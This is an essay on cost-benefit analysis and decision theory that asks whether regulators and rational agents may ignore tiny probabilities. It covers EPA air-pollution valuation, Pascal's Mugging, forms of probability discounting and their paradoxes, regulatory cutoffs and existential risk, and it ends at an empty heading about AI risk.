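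The EPA is also considering a cutoff. It may separate the effects of pollution above the national air quality standard from those below it, on the grounds that people widely see the standard as the divide between clean and unacceptable air. *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks* (Jones, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the standard for fine particles, a yearly average of 9 micrograms per cubic metre, in June 2026. Suppose a rule would lower the level in a city from 8.5 to 8 and, on a straight-line estimate, prevent 50 deaths a year. At $13 million per death prevented, the benefit would be $650 million a year. If the agency ignored effects below the standard, it would count the benefit as zero.

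Resources for the Future objects that the standard is a policy choice, not a level below which harm stops. When the EPA set it in 2024, the agency cited evidence of a straight-line relation between exposure and harm with no threshold, although it acknowledged more uncertainty below 8 micrograms. Some studies suggest that each microgram does more harm at low levels than at high ones. The EPA has also published ranges and confidence intervals for decades, so it could have dropped the single figures and kept the ranges. Its turbine analysis still gives dollar figures for industry's costs and savings, which are also uncertain.

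The change has some defenders. Business groups have long complained that the EPA uses the benefits of reducing fine particles to justify rules aimed at other pollutants, such as mercury, and Jeff Holmstead of the law firm Bracewell (2026) thinks the new policy could address this. Another law firm, Arnold & Porter (2026), disputes that the EPA now considers no air pollution controls worth their cost. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026) takes the middle position that the agency tended to exaggerate these benefits but should not stop counting them altogether.

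Uncertainty is a reason to lower an estimate or widen its range. If the EPA thought there was an even chance that particles are harmless below the standard, it could count 25 deaths in the city instead of 50. Leaving the benefit out of the total has the same effect as valuing it at zero, a figure that almost nobody defends.

The omission does not always change the answer. In February 2026 the EPA repealed parts of its 2024 limits on mercury and other toxic metals from power plants. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Repeal of Amendments* (2026) puts the savings at $670 million over ten years and counts that sum as the net benefit, although the agency expects up to 1,500 more pounds of mercury a year. Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards* reports that the 2024 estimates were $860 million in costs and $430 million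 in health and climate benefits. If only the effects that the agency could price are counted, the linear rule would also have supported the repeal.

Valuing small risks in proportion would not have supported repealing the carbon rules for power plants. When the EPA proposed the repeal in June 2025, it still put a dollar value on the health effects. It expected the repeal to save $9.6 billion to $19 billion and cause $76 billion to $130 billion in harm from particles and ozone, according to American Action Forum's *Trump To Repeal All GHG Regulations on Power Plants*. In September 2026 the agency signed a final rule repealing key parts of the 2024 standards and claimed savings of about $310 billion, as Jones (2026) reports in *EPA Emissions Repeal*. It had already claimed savings of more than $1.3 trillion from ending greenhouse gas limits for vehicles.

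In November, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* put the total harm from the extra air pollution from power plants and light-duty vehicles at about $780 billion. That figure excludes damage from climate change and is roughly half of the savings the EPA claims, though the two totals do not cover exactly the same vehicles.

### What linear valuation cannot settle

The value of a statistical life (VSL) measures what people pay to avoid small risks to themselves, and it becomes less meaningful as the risk grows. At a VSL of $13 million, removing a 1 in 10 chance of death would be worth $1.3 million, which is more than most people have.

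The linear rule also assumes that deaths are separate events. A one-in-a-million risk that falls independently on each of 340 million people will kill about 340 of them. A one-in-a-million chance that all 340 million die together has the same expected number of deaths, so the rule values it at the same $4.4 billion. But the second risk could destroy the country, and no wage study measures what people would pay to prevent that. At $13 million each, the world's 8 billion lives come to about $104,000 trillion, or roughly 900 years of global output. Nobody could pay that much, so the figure cannot represent anyone's willingness to pay. The figure also leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

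Another difficulty arises when nobody knows the probability. The economist Frank Knight distinguished in 1921 between risk, where people can assign probabilities to outcomes, and uncertainty, where they cannot. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers what regulators should do under uncertainty. Many economists deny that such uncertainty exists, arguing that people's choices always imply some probability. Sunstein replies that a dog's choices also imply probabilities, but the dog may still have no idea how likely a danger is.

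A regulator can sometimes make a decision with only a range of estimates. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the regulator should adopt it. The EPA's 2025 figures for power plants would have been enough for a decision of this kind, because the lowest estimate of the harm was four times the highest estimate of the savings.

This method fails if the range runs from almost nothing to catastrophe. One alternative is the maximin rule, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, adapting John Rawls, defends it when people cannot assign reliable probabilities, care little about what they would give up, and face an outcome they could hardly accept. Sunstein objects that real precautions usually cost a great deal. A society that spent heavily on every possible catastrophe might have nothing left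 for serious harms with a 90 percent chance of happening.

Sunstein therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Regulators can often give rough answers to both questions without knowing the worst case's probability. Sunstein considers strong precautions reasonable when a catastrophe is possible and waiting for more information would be imprudent, even if the precautions later prove excessive.

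A cutoff is no easier to apply under this kind of uncertainty. An official can use one without knowing the exact probability, but only if the probability is clearly below the line. Gardiner's rule also contains a cutoff, since it covers only "realistic" threats. As Sunstein notes, dismissing a threat as unrealistic requires a judgement about its probability.

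## Can ignoring tiny probabilities be rational?

A regulator may use a cutoff to save time. Philosophers ask whether someone with unlimited time could also be right to treat a tiny probability as zero. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, the answer is no. A rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is a probability-weighted average of the value of every possible outcome, however improbable.

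This rule gives strange advice when the prize is enormous. In a thought experiment called Pascal's Mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. Suppose you put the chance that he is telling the truth at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is still

10^18 × (1 / 10^16) = 100 happy days,

so the rule seems to tell you to pay. If you trust him less than that, he can promise more.

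Monton (2019) argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people who maximize expected utility in such cases will very probably ruin themselves and gain nothing. Monton would count very small probabilities as zero, however good or bad the outcome. The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli made the same proposal in the eighteenth century for the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2^*n* if the first heads comes on toss *n*. Each possible *n* adds (1/2^*n*) × $2^*n* = $1 to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite. Yet few people would pay much to play.

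### Where to put the cutoff

The French naturalist Buffon and the mathematician Condorcet based their cutoffs on risks of death that they thought sensible people ignore. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) compares their figures with Monton's. The last column below gives the value of the St. Petersburg game if we ignore prizes less likely than each cutoff.

| Author | Cutoff | Reason | Value of the game |
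|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day | $13 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | Difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37 | $17 |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Roughly the chance of 50 tails in a row | $50 |

Monton's cutoff is 200 billion times lower than Buffon's, but it makes the game worth only about four times as much. The choice of cutoff matters more in Pascal's Mugging. Someone who thought there was a 1 in a quadrillion chance that the stranger was telling the truth would still have to pay, because that probability is above Monton's cutoff. Kosonen doubts that any cutoff would rule out all the objectionable choices without also ruling out acceptable ones. Monton thinks each person may choose their own cutoff, within reason.

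Buffon's reason also depends on measuring the risk over a single day. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a day comes to about 3.6 percent a year, 36 times HSE's upper limit for workers. A man who sensibly ignores the risk on any one day might still be wise to make a will because of the risk over a year.

### What to leave out

In the simplest version of probability discounting, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, you drop every outcome whose probability is below the cutoff *t* and scale up the rest so that they add to 1. If outcome *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and utility *u*ᵢ, the value of an option is

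Σ *p*ᵢ*u*ᵢ ÷ Σ *p*ᵢ, counting only outcomes with *p*ᵢ ≥ *t*.

Pruss (2022) describes a game where this formula fails. A computer picks a whole number at random between −1 and some large number, and you win that many dollars. If the largest number is 19,998, there are 20,000 equally likely results and the average prize is $9,998.50. But each result has a probability of 1 in 20,000, which is below Buffon's cutoff, so you would drop them all and have nothing left to average.

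You could instead ignore improbable states of the world. A state is a way things might turn out, such as the number a computer picks, and an outcome is what you get as a result. Many improbable states may lead to the same outcome, so an outcome can be more probable than any of the states that lead to it.

In tail discounting, you rank the outcomes from worst to best and ignore the two ends. In Pruss's game, you would ignore only the lowest and highest numbers, and the average would stay the same. Kosonen also describes a similar method, stochastic discounting, in which you cap extreme outcomes instead of ignoring them. If your chance of winning at least $1 million is below the cutoff, you count that prize as the largest amount you have a high enough chance of reaching.

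### Dominance

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, object that a cutoff can hide an obvious difference between two options:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Option B | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Option A dominates B because it is at least as good in every state and better in state 3. If state 3 is improbable enough to ignore, the two options rank equally. Lundgren and Stefánsson imagine an analyst ranking paints for a playground purely by their health risks. One paint is harmless, and another can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. An analyst who ignores that risk will rank the two paints equally.

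The philosopher Martin Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* offers two replies. The first is to accept the result, since anyone who may ignore state 3 may also treat the options as equivalent. The second, more convincing reply is to break ties by ordinary expected utility, in which case the analyst would choose the harmless paint.

Breaking ties does not save naive discounting, as Kosonen shows with a cutoff of 3 percent:

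| | State 1 (49%) | State 2 (1%) | State 3 (1%) | State 4 (49%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option C | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Option D | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Option D is never worse than C and pays $90 more in state 2. Under either option, the chance of winning $100 is below the cutoff, so you drop that prize and rescale the rest:

- C: (0.50 × $10) ÷ 0.99 ≈ $5.05
- D: (0.49 × $10) ÷ 0.98 = $5.00

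The options are not tied, so a tie-breaking rule does not apply, and you choose the worse one. Raising the prize in state 2 made D look worse because it moved that state into the part you ignore.

With a cap, you would count $100 as $10. Both options give a 51 percent chance of at least $10, so each is worth $5.10, and the tie-breaker correctly picks D. Tail discounting also avoids such mistakes.

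Dropping improbable states gives the right answer here too, but it can make preferences run in a circle. In another of Kosonen's examples, a computer picks a number from 1 to 100 and the cutoff is 2 percent:

- X pays $1,000 on 1 or 2, and otherwise nothing.
- Y always pays $10.
- Z pays $1,000 on 1, and otherwise $1.

When you compare X with Y, the numbers 1 and 2 make the same difference, so you treat them as one state with a probability of 2 percent. That is high enough to count, and X wins by $20 to $10. When you compare Y with Z, only the number 1 is special. You ignore it, and Y wins by $10 to $1. When you compare Z with X, the numbers 1 and 2 have different effects, so they are separate states of 1 percent each. You ignore both, and Z wins by $1 to nothing. You therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and a dealer could charge you a little for each swap until you were back with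 the option you started with.

You could avoid the circle by dividing up the states for all three options at once, and you would choose Y. But if the dealer then withdrew Z, you would switch to X, even though you hadn't chosen Z.

### Dividing a risk into smaller ones

Smith gives the example of a homeowner who wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One house in 10,000 of that age and area has asbestos in the walls, blue in half of those houses and brown in the other half. If the cutoff is 1 in 15,000 and the owner considers each type separately, each has a probability of 1 in 20,000, and he may ignore both and drill. If he considers asbestos of any kind, the probability is 1 in 10,000 and he has to take it into account, even though the danger is the same. He could also list every possible mixture of plaster, wood and dust as a separate outcome, until each one fell below the cutoff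 and he could ignore them all.

An obvious fix is to treat outcomes as the same if you have no preference between them. Blue and brown asbestos would then count as one outcome if they were equally harmful. But if one were slightly worse, they would count as two outcomes again, and you would ignore both.

The tail versions handle this better because they add up probabilities before applying the cutoff. Suppose blue asbestos is slightly worse than brown. The chance of something at least as bad as brown asbestos is then 1 in 10,000, which is above the cutoff, so the owner cannot ignore that chance. At most, he may treat blue asbestos as if it were brown.

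Versions that ignore improbable states lack that protection. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities makes decisions depend on how the agent divides up the possibilities, and that this seriously undermines rational choice.

### Objections to every version

Tail discounting adds up the possible outcomes of one decision, but not the risks across many decisions. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out that a 1 in 100 risk of human extinction per century is about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. Someone who decided every minute whether to take a precaution could therefore ignore the risk for the whole century.

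The same problem arises when different people decide. The philosopher Martin Peterson wrote that nobody seems to doubt that a lifetime risk of 1 in a trillion is negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson point out that if 10^20 people were alive and each faced this risk, the expected number of deaths would be 100 million. They conclude that the cutoff has to depend on how many people are exposed, but this creates a dilemma about which group to count.

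Suppose 100,000 towns of 1,000 people each decide whether to allow a chemical that kills 1 in 20 million people. In each town, the chance of a death is

1,000 × (1 / 20,000,000) = 1 / 20,000.

Under Buffon's cutoff, every town council may ignore the risk, even though the expected number of deaths across the country is five and the chance of at least one is over 99 percent. The cutoff was meant to exclude risks that make no difference, but when each town applies it separately, it also excludes this one.

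If officials apply the cutoff to the whole country instead, they should also include future generations and every other chemical they expect to approve. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that nobody can do this. If they are right, this undermines the defence of cutoffs as shortcuts for people with limited time, which Adler considers the only possible defence.

This part of the dilemma seems overstated. A rough national total is often enough to show that a risk is far above or far below a cutoff, and agencies routinely calculate such totals. But needing a total at all is a real disadvantage of cutoffs. Officials who multiply probabilities by values don't need one, because each council can count its 1 in 20,000 chance of a death and the results will add up correctly. If each council applies a cutoff instead, it counts its risk as zero, so the sum across all 100,000 councils is also zero.

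Kosonen gives two other cases of this kind. In one, a man fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. The bullet will probably hit somebody, but each person's chance of being hit is small enough to ignore and everyone enjoys the noise, so the shot seems good for each individual. In the other, an asteroid is heading for the Earth, and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it. Together they would almost certainly succeed, but if each operator ignores that tiny chance, nobody fires and the asteroid hits.

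The operators could avoid disaster by asking what they can achieve as a group. The right decision for one operator would then depend on how many others exist, even if those others are far away and their chances of success are independent of hers. Kosonen considers this a further drawback.

A cutoff also causes a problem for decisions made over time. Suppose the cutoff is 1 in 10,000 and you hold a lottery ticket that pays $100 if you guess at least five of seven numbers, which has a chance of 1 in 1,000. If you guess five, the organiser will offer to swap your ticket for one that pays $10 million if you have guessed all seven. The chance of guessing all seven is 1 in a million today, but it will be 1 in 1,000 once you know that five are right. You would then value the second ticket at $10,000 and accept the swap.

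Today, though, the second ticket is worth nothing to you, because its chance of winning is below the cutoff. You can foresee that you will swap for it whenever your own ticket would have paid out. You would therefore pay a cent now to cancel the offer, even though you could keep your ticket for free by refusing to swap.

Kosonen uses such tickets to argue against the related idea of ignoring whatever you know will not happen, but the same trap works against every version of probability discounting, including the tail versions. One way out is to make a plan at the start and stick to it, but Kosonen finds that this leads to untenable results in other cases. The trap needs an unusual series of offers, but a government could make a similar mistake in practice if it refused to prepare for an improbable emergency but would spend heavily on it at the first warning sign.

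Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities, including tail discounting, leads either to circular preferences or to verdicts as extreme as those it was meant to prevent. Letting the cutoff vary with the context does not help.

The tail versions have their own difficulty, because "best" and "worst" must be measured from a starting point. Suppose you have $2,000, the cutoff is 2 percent, and a gamble has a 1 percent chance of losing you $1,000 and otherwise pays $10. If you cap gains and losses measured from your present position, you ignore the loss and prefer the gamble to a certain $1. If you cap your final wealth instead, you are certain to have at least $1,000 whichever you choose, so the loss counts and you take the dollar. The second method also needs an absolute zero for how well a life or a world is going, which is hard to define.

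### Ignoring the abnormal instead

Smith proposes replacing the probability cutoff with a test of whether an outcome would be abnormal, meaning that it would need a special explanation if it happened. A fatal crash on a short drive to the shops would need one, such as brake failure. A particular lottery ticket being drawn would not, however many tickets there were, because one of them has to be drawn. Under this test, you may ignore the risk of the crash, but if you enter an innocent person in a lottery with one fatal ticket, you may not ignore the risk of their death, even if it is less likely than the crash. Probability still determines how much weight the remaining possibilities get.

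This deals with the asbestos case. Finding asbestos of either colour is exactly as abnormal as finding the less abnormal of the two, so if a risk is too normal to ignore, dividing it can never make every part abnormal enough to ignore. It also avoids the dominance problem if ties go to the option with the higher expected utility, because the agent ignores the same states for every option.

Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that some abnormal dangers are severe or cheap to prevent. Their examples are early Lyme disease, which may have no symptoms, and very high levels of radon, a radioactive gas, in building materials. Smith answers that abnormality depends on the evidence. A person with no symptoms and no known tick bite may reasonably ignore Lyme disease when booking a holiday, but finding a bite could change that. High radon levels would be abnormal in materials that had passed a thorough test,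 but a low average level across materials would not be enough to make them abnormal.

Smith accepts that the theory sometimes allows people to ignore extreme dangers. One route to the supermarket might carry a slightly higher chance of hitting a diplomat's car and so of starting a nuclear war. If a shopper multiplied that chance by the harm, the result could outweigh the distance and the prices. Ignoring the risk seems right for a shopper, but it would be a poor policy for officials trying to prevent nuclear war, who need to plan for strange chains of events. Smith's theory lets them plan for such events because it permits people to ignore abnormal risks but never requires it.

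A harder case, which Smith leaves open, is a damaged building whose roof rests on 20 supports and will fall if any of them fails. Engineers have tested each support, so the failure of any one would be abnormal. The failure of at least one is then equally abnormal, and a tenant might be allowed to ignore it. But if each support has an independent 2 percent chance of failing, the chance that the roof falls is

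1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33 percent.

Abnormality does not add up the way probability does, which protects Smith's theory in the asbestos case but causes the problem here. According to *Three conceptions of risk*, proponents of this account concede that it cannot do everything a notion of risk must do.

### Defences based on knowledge

In *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, Aven and Seif (2022) defend the cutoff as useful for handling risk in practice. They argue that the debate has relied too heavily on probabilities and should also consider uncertainty. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) respond by clarifying the dilemma they had posed about local and national decisions.

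A knowledge threshold could mean, for instance, that an analyst may ignore a small probability only if strong evidence supports it. This would be a sensible safeguard, and under international nuclear guidance, designers should already have a "high level of confidence" before they treat an accident as practically eliminated. But the threshold does not answer the objections above, because in the playground example the analyst can be certain that one paint carries a tiny risk and the other carries none. Lundgren and Stefánsson had already argued in 2020 that the same problems return at every level of certainty for which someone sets a cutoff.

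Weak evidence might instead be a reason to round a probability down. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* discusses a gambler at an unfamiliar casino who thinks it equally likely that the roulette wheel is fair or that it always lands on black. The gambler's probability for red is

0.5 × 0.4737 + 0.5 × 0 ≈ 0.24,

although neither wheel has that chance of landing on red. Many tiny probabilities are mixtures of this kind, and they partly reflect ignorance about which model is right. That is a good reason to distrust their exact values, but it does not show that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues' argument about colliders points the other way, since a possible flaw in a safety report can make a disaster far more likely than the report's own estimate.

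### The alternatives also have costs

Someone who rejects cutoffs still has to answer the mugger. The usual answer is to put an upper limit on utility, so that no promise can be good enough to make up for its improbability. Kosonen shows that this has odd results too. Suppose the outcomes of two options depend on a coin toss. The first option creates a vast number of happy lives on heads and gives one person a headache on tails. The second creates far more happy lives on heads but gives two people headaches on tails. If the utility of the first option's happy lives is already close to the limit, the extra lives add almost nothing, and the second headache can outweigh them all.

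Kosonen concludes that every approach to these cases requires giving up some principle that seems compelling. On that view, a person who uses tail discounting with an extremely low cutoff is not clearly less rational than one who pays the mugger or one who puts a limit on the value of happy lives. But giving up such a principle is justified only where ordinary expected utility theory leads to absurd choices. It doesn't do so for a one-in-a-million chance of a single death, so Pascal's Mugging is no reason to ignore such a risk.

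## Does regulators' practice support ignoring tiny probabilities?

Many of the objections to probability discounting use invented cases, with strange lotteries and dealers who offer endless swaps. A defender of the view could answer that real institutions have ignored tiny risks for decades. As an argument, this has three premises:

1. Competent institutions ignore sufficiently improbable harms.
2. On reflection, it is reasonable of them to do so.
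3. A sound theory of rational choice permits whatever is reasonable on reflection.

It would follow that a sound theory permits people to ignore sufficiently improbable harms.

### Do institutions ignore tiny risks, and should they?

According to Aven and Seif, practical risk analysis commonly uses the de minimis principle, and some rules fit that description. The FDA treats a drug residue with a lifetime cancer risk below one in a million as no residue at all, and analysts omit the rarest external hazards from a reactor's risk model. But many cutoffs don't lead anyone to ignore the risk. A British employer must still make a cheap repair that removes a "broadly acceptable" risk, and a bank must treat a borrower's chance of default as at least 0.03 percent.

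Institutions also spend a lot guarding against improbable harms. Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, points out that people routinely reduce or insure against risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million and regard this as ordinary prudence. Airliners, for example, have more than one engine and can reach a nearby airport if an engine fails, and pilots practice for this in simulators. If practice is evidence about rational choice, these precautions are evidence against any general cutoff above 1 in a million, including Buffon's and Condorcet's.

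Ignoring a risk is reasonable in some cases and not in others. It was unreasonable, for example, for TEPCO to leave its generators exposed to flooding. When officials can defend a cutoff, it is usually for a reason other than the low probability, such as that the estimate is deliberately high or that a study would cost more than it could save.

Regulators sometimes adopt de minimis standards for legal reasons. In a chapter of Whipple's book, Joseph Fiksel notes that American statutes often contain absolute requirements that nobody can realistically meet. An agency bound by such a requirement needs a way to exempt trivial cases, whichever theory of rational choice is correct.

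It is also doubtful that regulators' practice shows that tiny probabilities should be ignored in theory, since ignoring them may just be a useful approximation. A builder can sensibly use 3.14 for π even though π is not exactly 3.14.

### Adler's case against cutoffs

Adler thinks cutoffs are at best shortcuts of this kind. He imagines an ideal official who has unlimited time and intelligence, follows moral rules conscientiously, and is uncertain only about what will happen. If morality is about promoting welfare, she should choose the policy with the highest expected welfare. The usual formula averages welfare with and without any outcome *O*, weighted by probability. As *O* becomes less likely, the weights shift gradually towards welfare without it, with no threshold at which *O* stops counting. Suppose *O* is an accident that would kill 1,000 people. At a probability of 4 in a million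 it contributes 0.004 expected deaths, at 2 in a million 0.002, and at 1 in a million 0.001. A cutoff of 1.5 in a million would change the last figure to zero, which nothing in the formula justifies.

A rule with a cutoff might give nearly the same answers as the formula. Adler replies that any rule not equivalent to the formula will sometimes pick a different policy. An official who could calculate effortlessly would have no reason to accept even rare mistakes.

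Many safety laws put health ahead of other kinds of welfare. This doesn't support ignoring tiny probabilities, because an official who wants to maximise expected health still weights each outcome by its probability, but measures outcomes in years of healthy life, for example, instead of welfare.

Adler also gives a counterexample to a defense of the cutoff based on rights, which looks more promising because it is natural to think that one person wrongs another only by imposing more than a trivial risk. A man plays Russian roulette with someone else's life for fun, using a bomb that has a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding. If it explodes, he has surely wronged the victim. A defender could limit the cutoff to risks that nobody imposes on purpose, because activities such as driving have benefits. But then whether a risk is acceptable should depend on the activity's benefits. Adler imagines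 a pollutant that kills only people with a very rare mutation. A cutoff would excuse both a version that also greatly improves their health while they live and a version that does nothing for them.

The philosopher David McCarthy holds that every risk of death, however small, infringes a right, but that large enough benefits can justify it. Adler illustrates this with a factory process that saves $70 million a year and causes ten expected deaths. At $6 million per death, the harm is $60 million, so the benefit is only 7/6 of the harm, which is too little for anyone who takes rights seriously. If the risk were 100 times smaller and the savings stayed the same, the benefit would be about 117 times the harm, and the process might well be permissible. If the savings also shrank a hundredfold, the ratio would return to 7/6 and the process would be wrong again, although nobody's risk would exceed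 one in a million.

Some writers have proposed ignoring risks whose victims nobody could identify. Adler answers that identifying victims matters to a court assigning blame after a death, but much less to a regulator trying to prevent one. Lundgren and Stefánsson repeat an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which three substances each raise the risk of death by half a percentage point. The victims are easy to identify if the risk was previously almost zero, but if it was already 10 percent, the extra deaths cannot be distinguished from random variation, even though the added risk is the same.

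The remaining theories Adler considers are contractarian, meaning they derive moral rules from an imaginary agreement. If the parties are self-interested and maximise expected utility, as the economist John Harsanyi assumed, they count every probability, however small. Adler suspects but does not prove that an official who used a cutoff would sometimes reject an option that every party ranked first. If the parties follow John Rawls's maximin rule, even an extremely unlikely worst case can decide their choice, which is nearly the opposite of applying a cutoff. Adler does not settle what altruistic parties, such as those in T. M. Scanlon's theory, would choose.

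### Shortcuts for real officials

No official could remember even one complete possible history of the universe, let alone compare them all. Dropping improbable models and outcomes makes an analysis manageable, and screening out small risks avoids many full analyses. Adler accepts that this could justify some cutoffs. But tossing a coin would save even more effort, so officials need a way to tell good shortcuts from bad ones.

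The obvious test of a shortcut such as a cutoff is whether it produces better results than a full analysis, once the effort of analysis is counted. To apply this test exactly, the official would have to do the full analysis to learn which policy it supports, so checking the shortcut would take more work than not using it. Adler concludes that some cutoffs are probably justified, but that nobody has a method for identifying them.

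This problem seems less serious for an agency than for someone making a single decision. An agency that screens 2,000 chemicals could fully analyse 50 of those below its cutoff and see how often it had missed something important. This check could expose a bad cutoff, though it would not prove that a cutoff was optimal. The check would work poorly for very rare disasters, since a sample of 50 would probably contain none.

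Adler also considers officials who do not follow the rules faithfully, perhaps because they want to help an industry. A sharp numerical limit might restrain them better than a vague instruction to promote welfare. But checking a risk assessment is much harder than checking whether a car is doing 55 miles per hour, as the dispute over ethylene oxide's potency shows.

### How the practice differs from the philosophical view

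An official who exempts a risk may still have given it some weight. If removing a residue is worth $13,000 and studying it would cost $50,000, an official who multiplies probability by harm will leave it alone, and so will one who treats the probability as zero. They act differently only when the possible harm is large enough to make up for its low probability, so we can tell which of them regulators resemble only by looking at such cases.

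Most regulatory cutoffs cover harms with a natural limit, such as one person's death or one insurer's failure. Probability discounting is meant for prizes and disasters that can grow without limit, as in Pascal's Mugging. Regulators' success in ignoring tiny probabilities of limited harms is therefore weak evidence that doing so works when the stakes are unlimited.

Regulators often demand lower probabilities for larger harms, as with the Dutch dikes and the FAA's limit on expected casualties. Probability discounting instead uses the same cutoff however bad the outcome is.

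The cutoffs also vary widely. American flood maps use a yearly probability of 1 in 100, while some countries screen out accidents near a nuclear plant only below 1 in 10 million a year, which is 100,000 times lower. If probabilities below some point were too small for any rational person to consider, we might expect institutions to choose roughly similar cutoffs. The differences make more sense if each cutoff depends on the harm and the cost of preventing it.

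### What can be said for the argument

Some limits on very large harms are not scaled to the size of the harm, so the institutions that set them do seem to consider only its probability. COSPAR has accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance per mission of contaminating an ocean on another world, 100 times the risk of injury the FAA permits for one person near a launch. The American limit for launching nuclear material does not depend on how many people an accident would expose.

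But a limit on a risk is not permission to ignore it, and engineers clean spacecraft carefully to meet COSPAR's limit. Lundgren and Stefánsson distinguish ignoring a risk from accepting it. A patient may accept a high chance of side effects because a medicine is worth it, but she has still taken them into account. It is also unclear whether these limits would seem justified after careful thought. Kent criticized the collider reports because nobody had worked out beforehand what level of risk would be acceptable given the stakes.

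German law is a clearer example, because nobody has a legal duty to reduce a risk once it counts as residual. However, a risk that is irrelevant to a licence can still matter to other decisions. Parliament gave the residual risk of nuclear power great weight when it closed eight reactors in 2011.

The best argument from practice is that human thought is too limited to do without simplifications. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that nobody can treat every decision as fully uncertain. People reduce their many doubts to a probability, such as a 90 percent chance of rain, or to a plain belief that it will rain, and they make better decisions as a result. If no possible institution could manage without such simplifications, it seems odd to call them a departure from rationality, since they may be part of what rationality is for finite beings.

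This is a good reason not to search for every remote possibility, but a much weaker reason to drop one that somebody has already described and estimated, since keeping it in the calculation takes very little extra work. For example, by the time physicists were arguing about strangelets, they had already done most of the thinking that a cutoff would have saved.

In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith (2022) disputes Adler's view that only limited minds need cutoffs. Many people would refuse to kill an innocent person to prevent any number of mild headaches, yet would drive to a pharmacy to cure a friend's headache, despite a tiny chance of a fatal accident. If every headache is equally bad, ordinary expected utility theory can justify the refusal only by treating a death as infinitely bad. Any chance of a death is then infinitely bad too, so the theory forbids the drive. If people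 may ignore the tiny chance of an accident, they can keep both preferences.

Regulators' practice does little to support this argument, because most regulators put a finite price on preventing a death. An agency that values a death at $13 million and a headache at $5 must treat 2.6 million headaches as being as bad as one death, so it never faces the conflict. Smith also notes that someone could accept a theory with cutoffs without accepting the regulators' version.

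### Would a cutoff exclude the risk of extinction?

Longtermists hold that the effects of present actions on the far future matter most, partly because so many people may live then. They often prioritize existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023), Kosonen asks whether someone who ignores small probabilities could dismiss these risks.

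What Kosonen calls the "Low Risks Argument" is that existential catastrophes are too improbable to consider. The reply is that the estimates are far above any reasonable cutoff. Toby Ord put the total risk over the next 100 years at 1 in 6, and Kosonen considers 1 in 1,000 a very conservative figure for artificial intelligence alone. Dividing the risk into separate hours could bring each part below a cutoff, as with the two kinds of asbestos, but few people would find that convincing.

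Tail discounting would probably not exclude extinction, even if extinction were very unlikely. It removes only the best and worst outcomes, and Kosonen thinks there are substantial chances both of a future better than extinction and of one so full of suffering that it would be worse.

The figures look very different for one person's effect on the risk. Suppose a donor has $10,000, and $1 billion spent on AI safety would cut that 1 in 1,000 risk by one percent, or 1 in 100,000 in absolute terms. The donor's share of the reduction is

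(1 / 100,000) × ($10,000 / $1 billion) = 1 / 10,000,000,000.

Kosonen makes similar estimates for other causes:

| Use of $10,000 | Reduction in the chance of catastrophe over 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion |
| Preventing pandemics | 1 in 50 trillion |
| Detecting asteroids | 1 in 33,000 trillion |

All three probabilities are far below one in a million, so a donor who used that cutoff would buy malaria nets instead and save about 2.5 lives. With Monton's cutoff of 1 in 2 quadrillion, she would ignore only the asteroids. If she instead multiplied each probability by the number of lives at stake, AI safety would match the nets in expected lives saved once she expected 25 billion people to live after the next century. A population of 11 billion with a lifespan of 80 years would reach that number in about 180 years.

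Kosonen replies that if 100,000 donors each ignore their own effect, together they give up the whole 1 in 100,000 reduction, much like the operators who each decline to fire at an approaching asteroid. If the donors should consider what they can achieve as a group, the risk is no longer small enough to ignore. Otherwise, probability discounting leads groups into disasters they could have prevented, which is a reason to reject it.

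Considering the group instead of the individual donor has its own problems. Kosonen asks whether the group includes children, future generations or distant aliens, and the answer can change what the donor should do. The choice of cutoff also matters, since Buffon's would exclude even the group's 1 in 100,000. In *A New Defence of Probability Discounting*, where "discounting" means ordinary weighting by probability, Mintz-Woo (2016) adds that judging whole social practices is too coarse. Two practices may each be almost certain to kill somebody even though a single act of one is much more dangerous than a single act of the other. A donor who weights her own small effect in proportion to its probability avoids both difficulties, because she doesn't need to know who else is giving.

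Regulators mostly apply their cutoffs to the risk from a hazard, not to how much one official changes that risk. The NRC comes closest to an exception when it gives less scrutiny to plant changes that add very little to the chance of core damage. But a mechanic who checks one bolt on an airliner may lower the chance of a crash by less than one in a billion, and no airline would accept that as a reason to skip the check.

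## What would these standards imply for catastrophic risk from AI?

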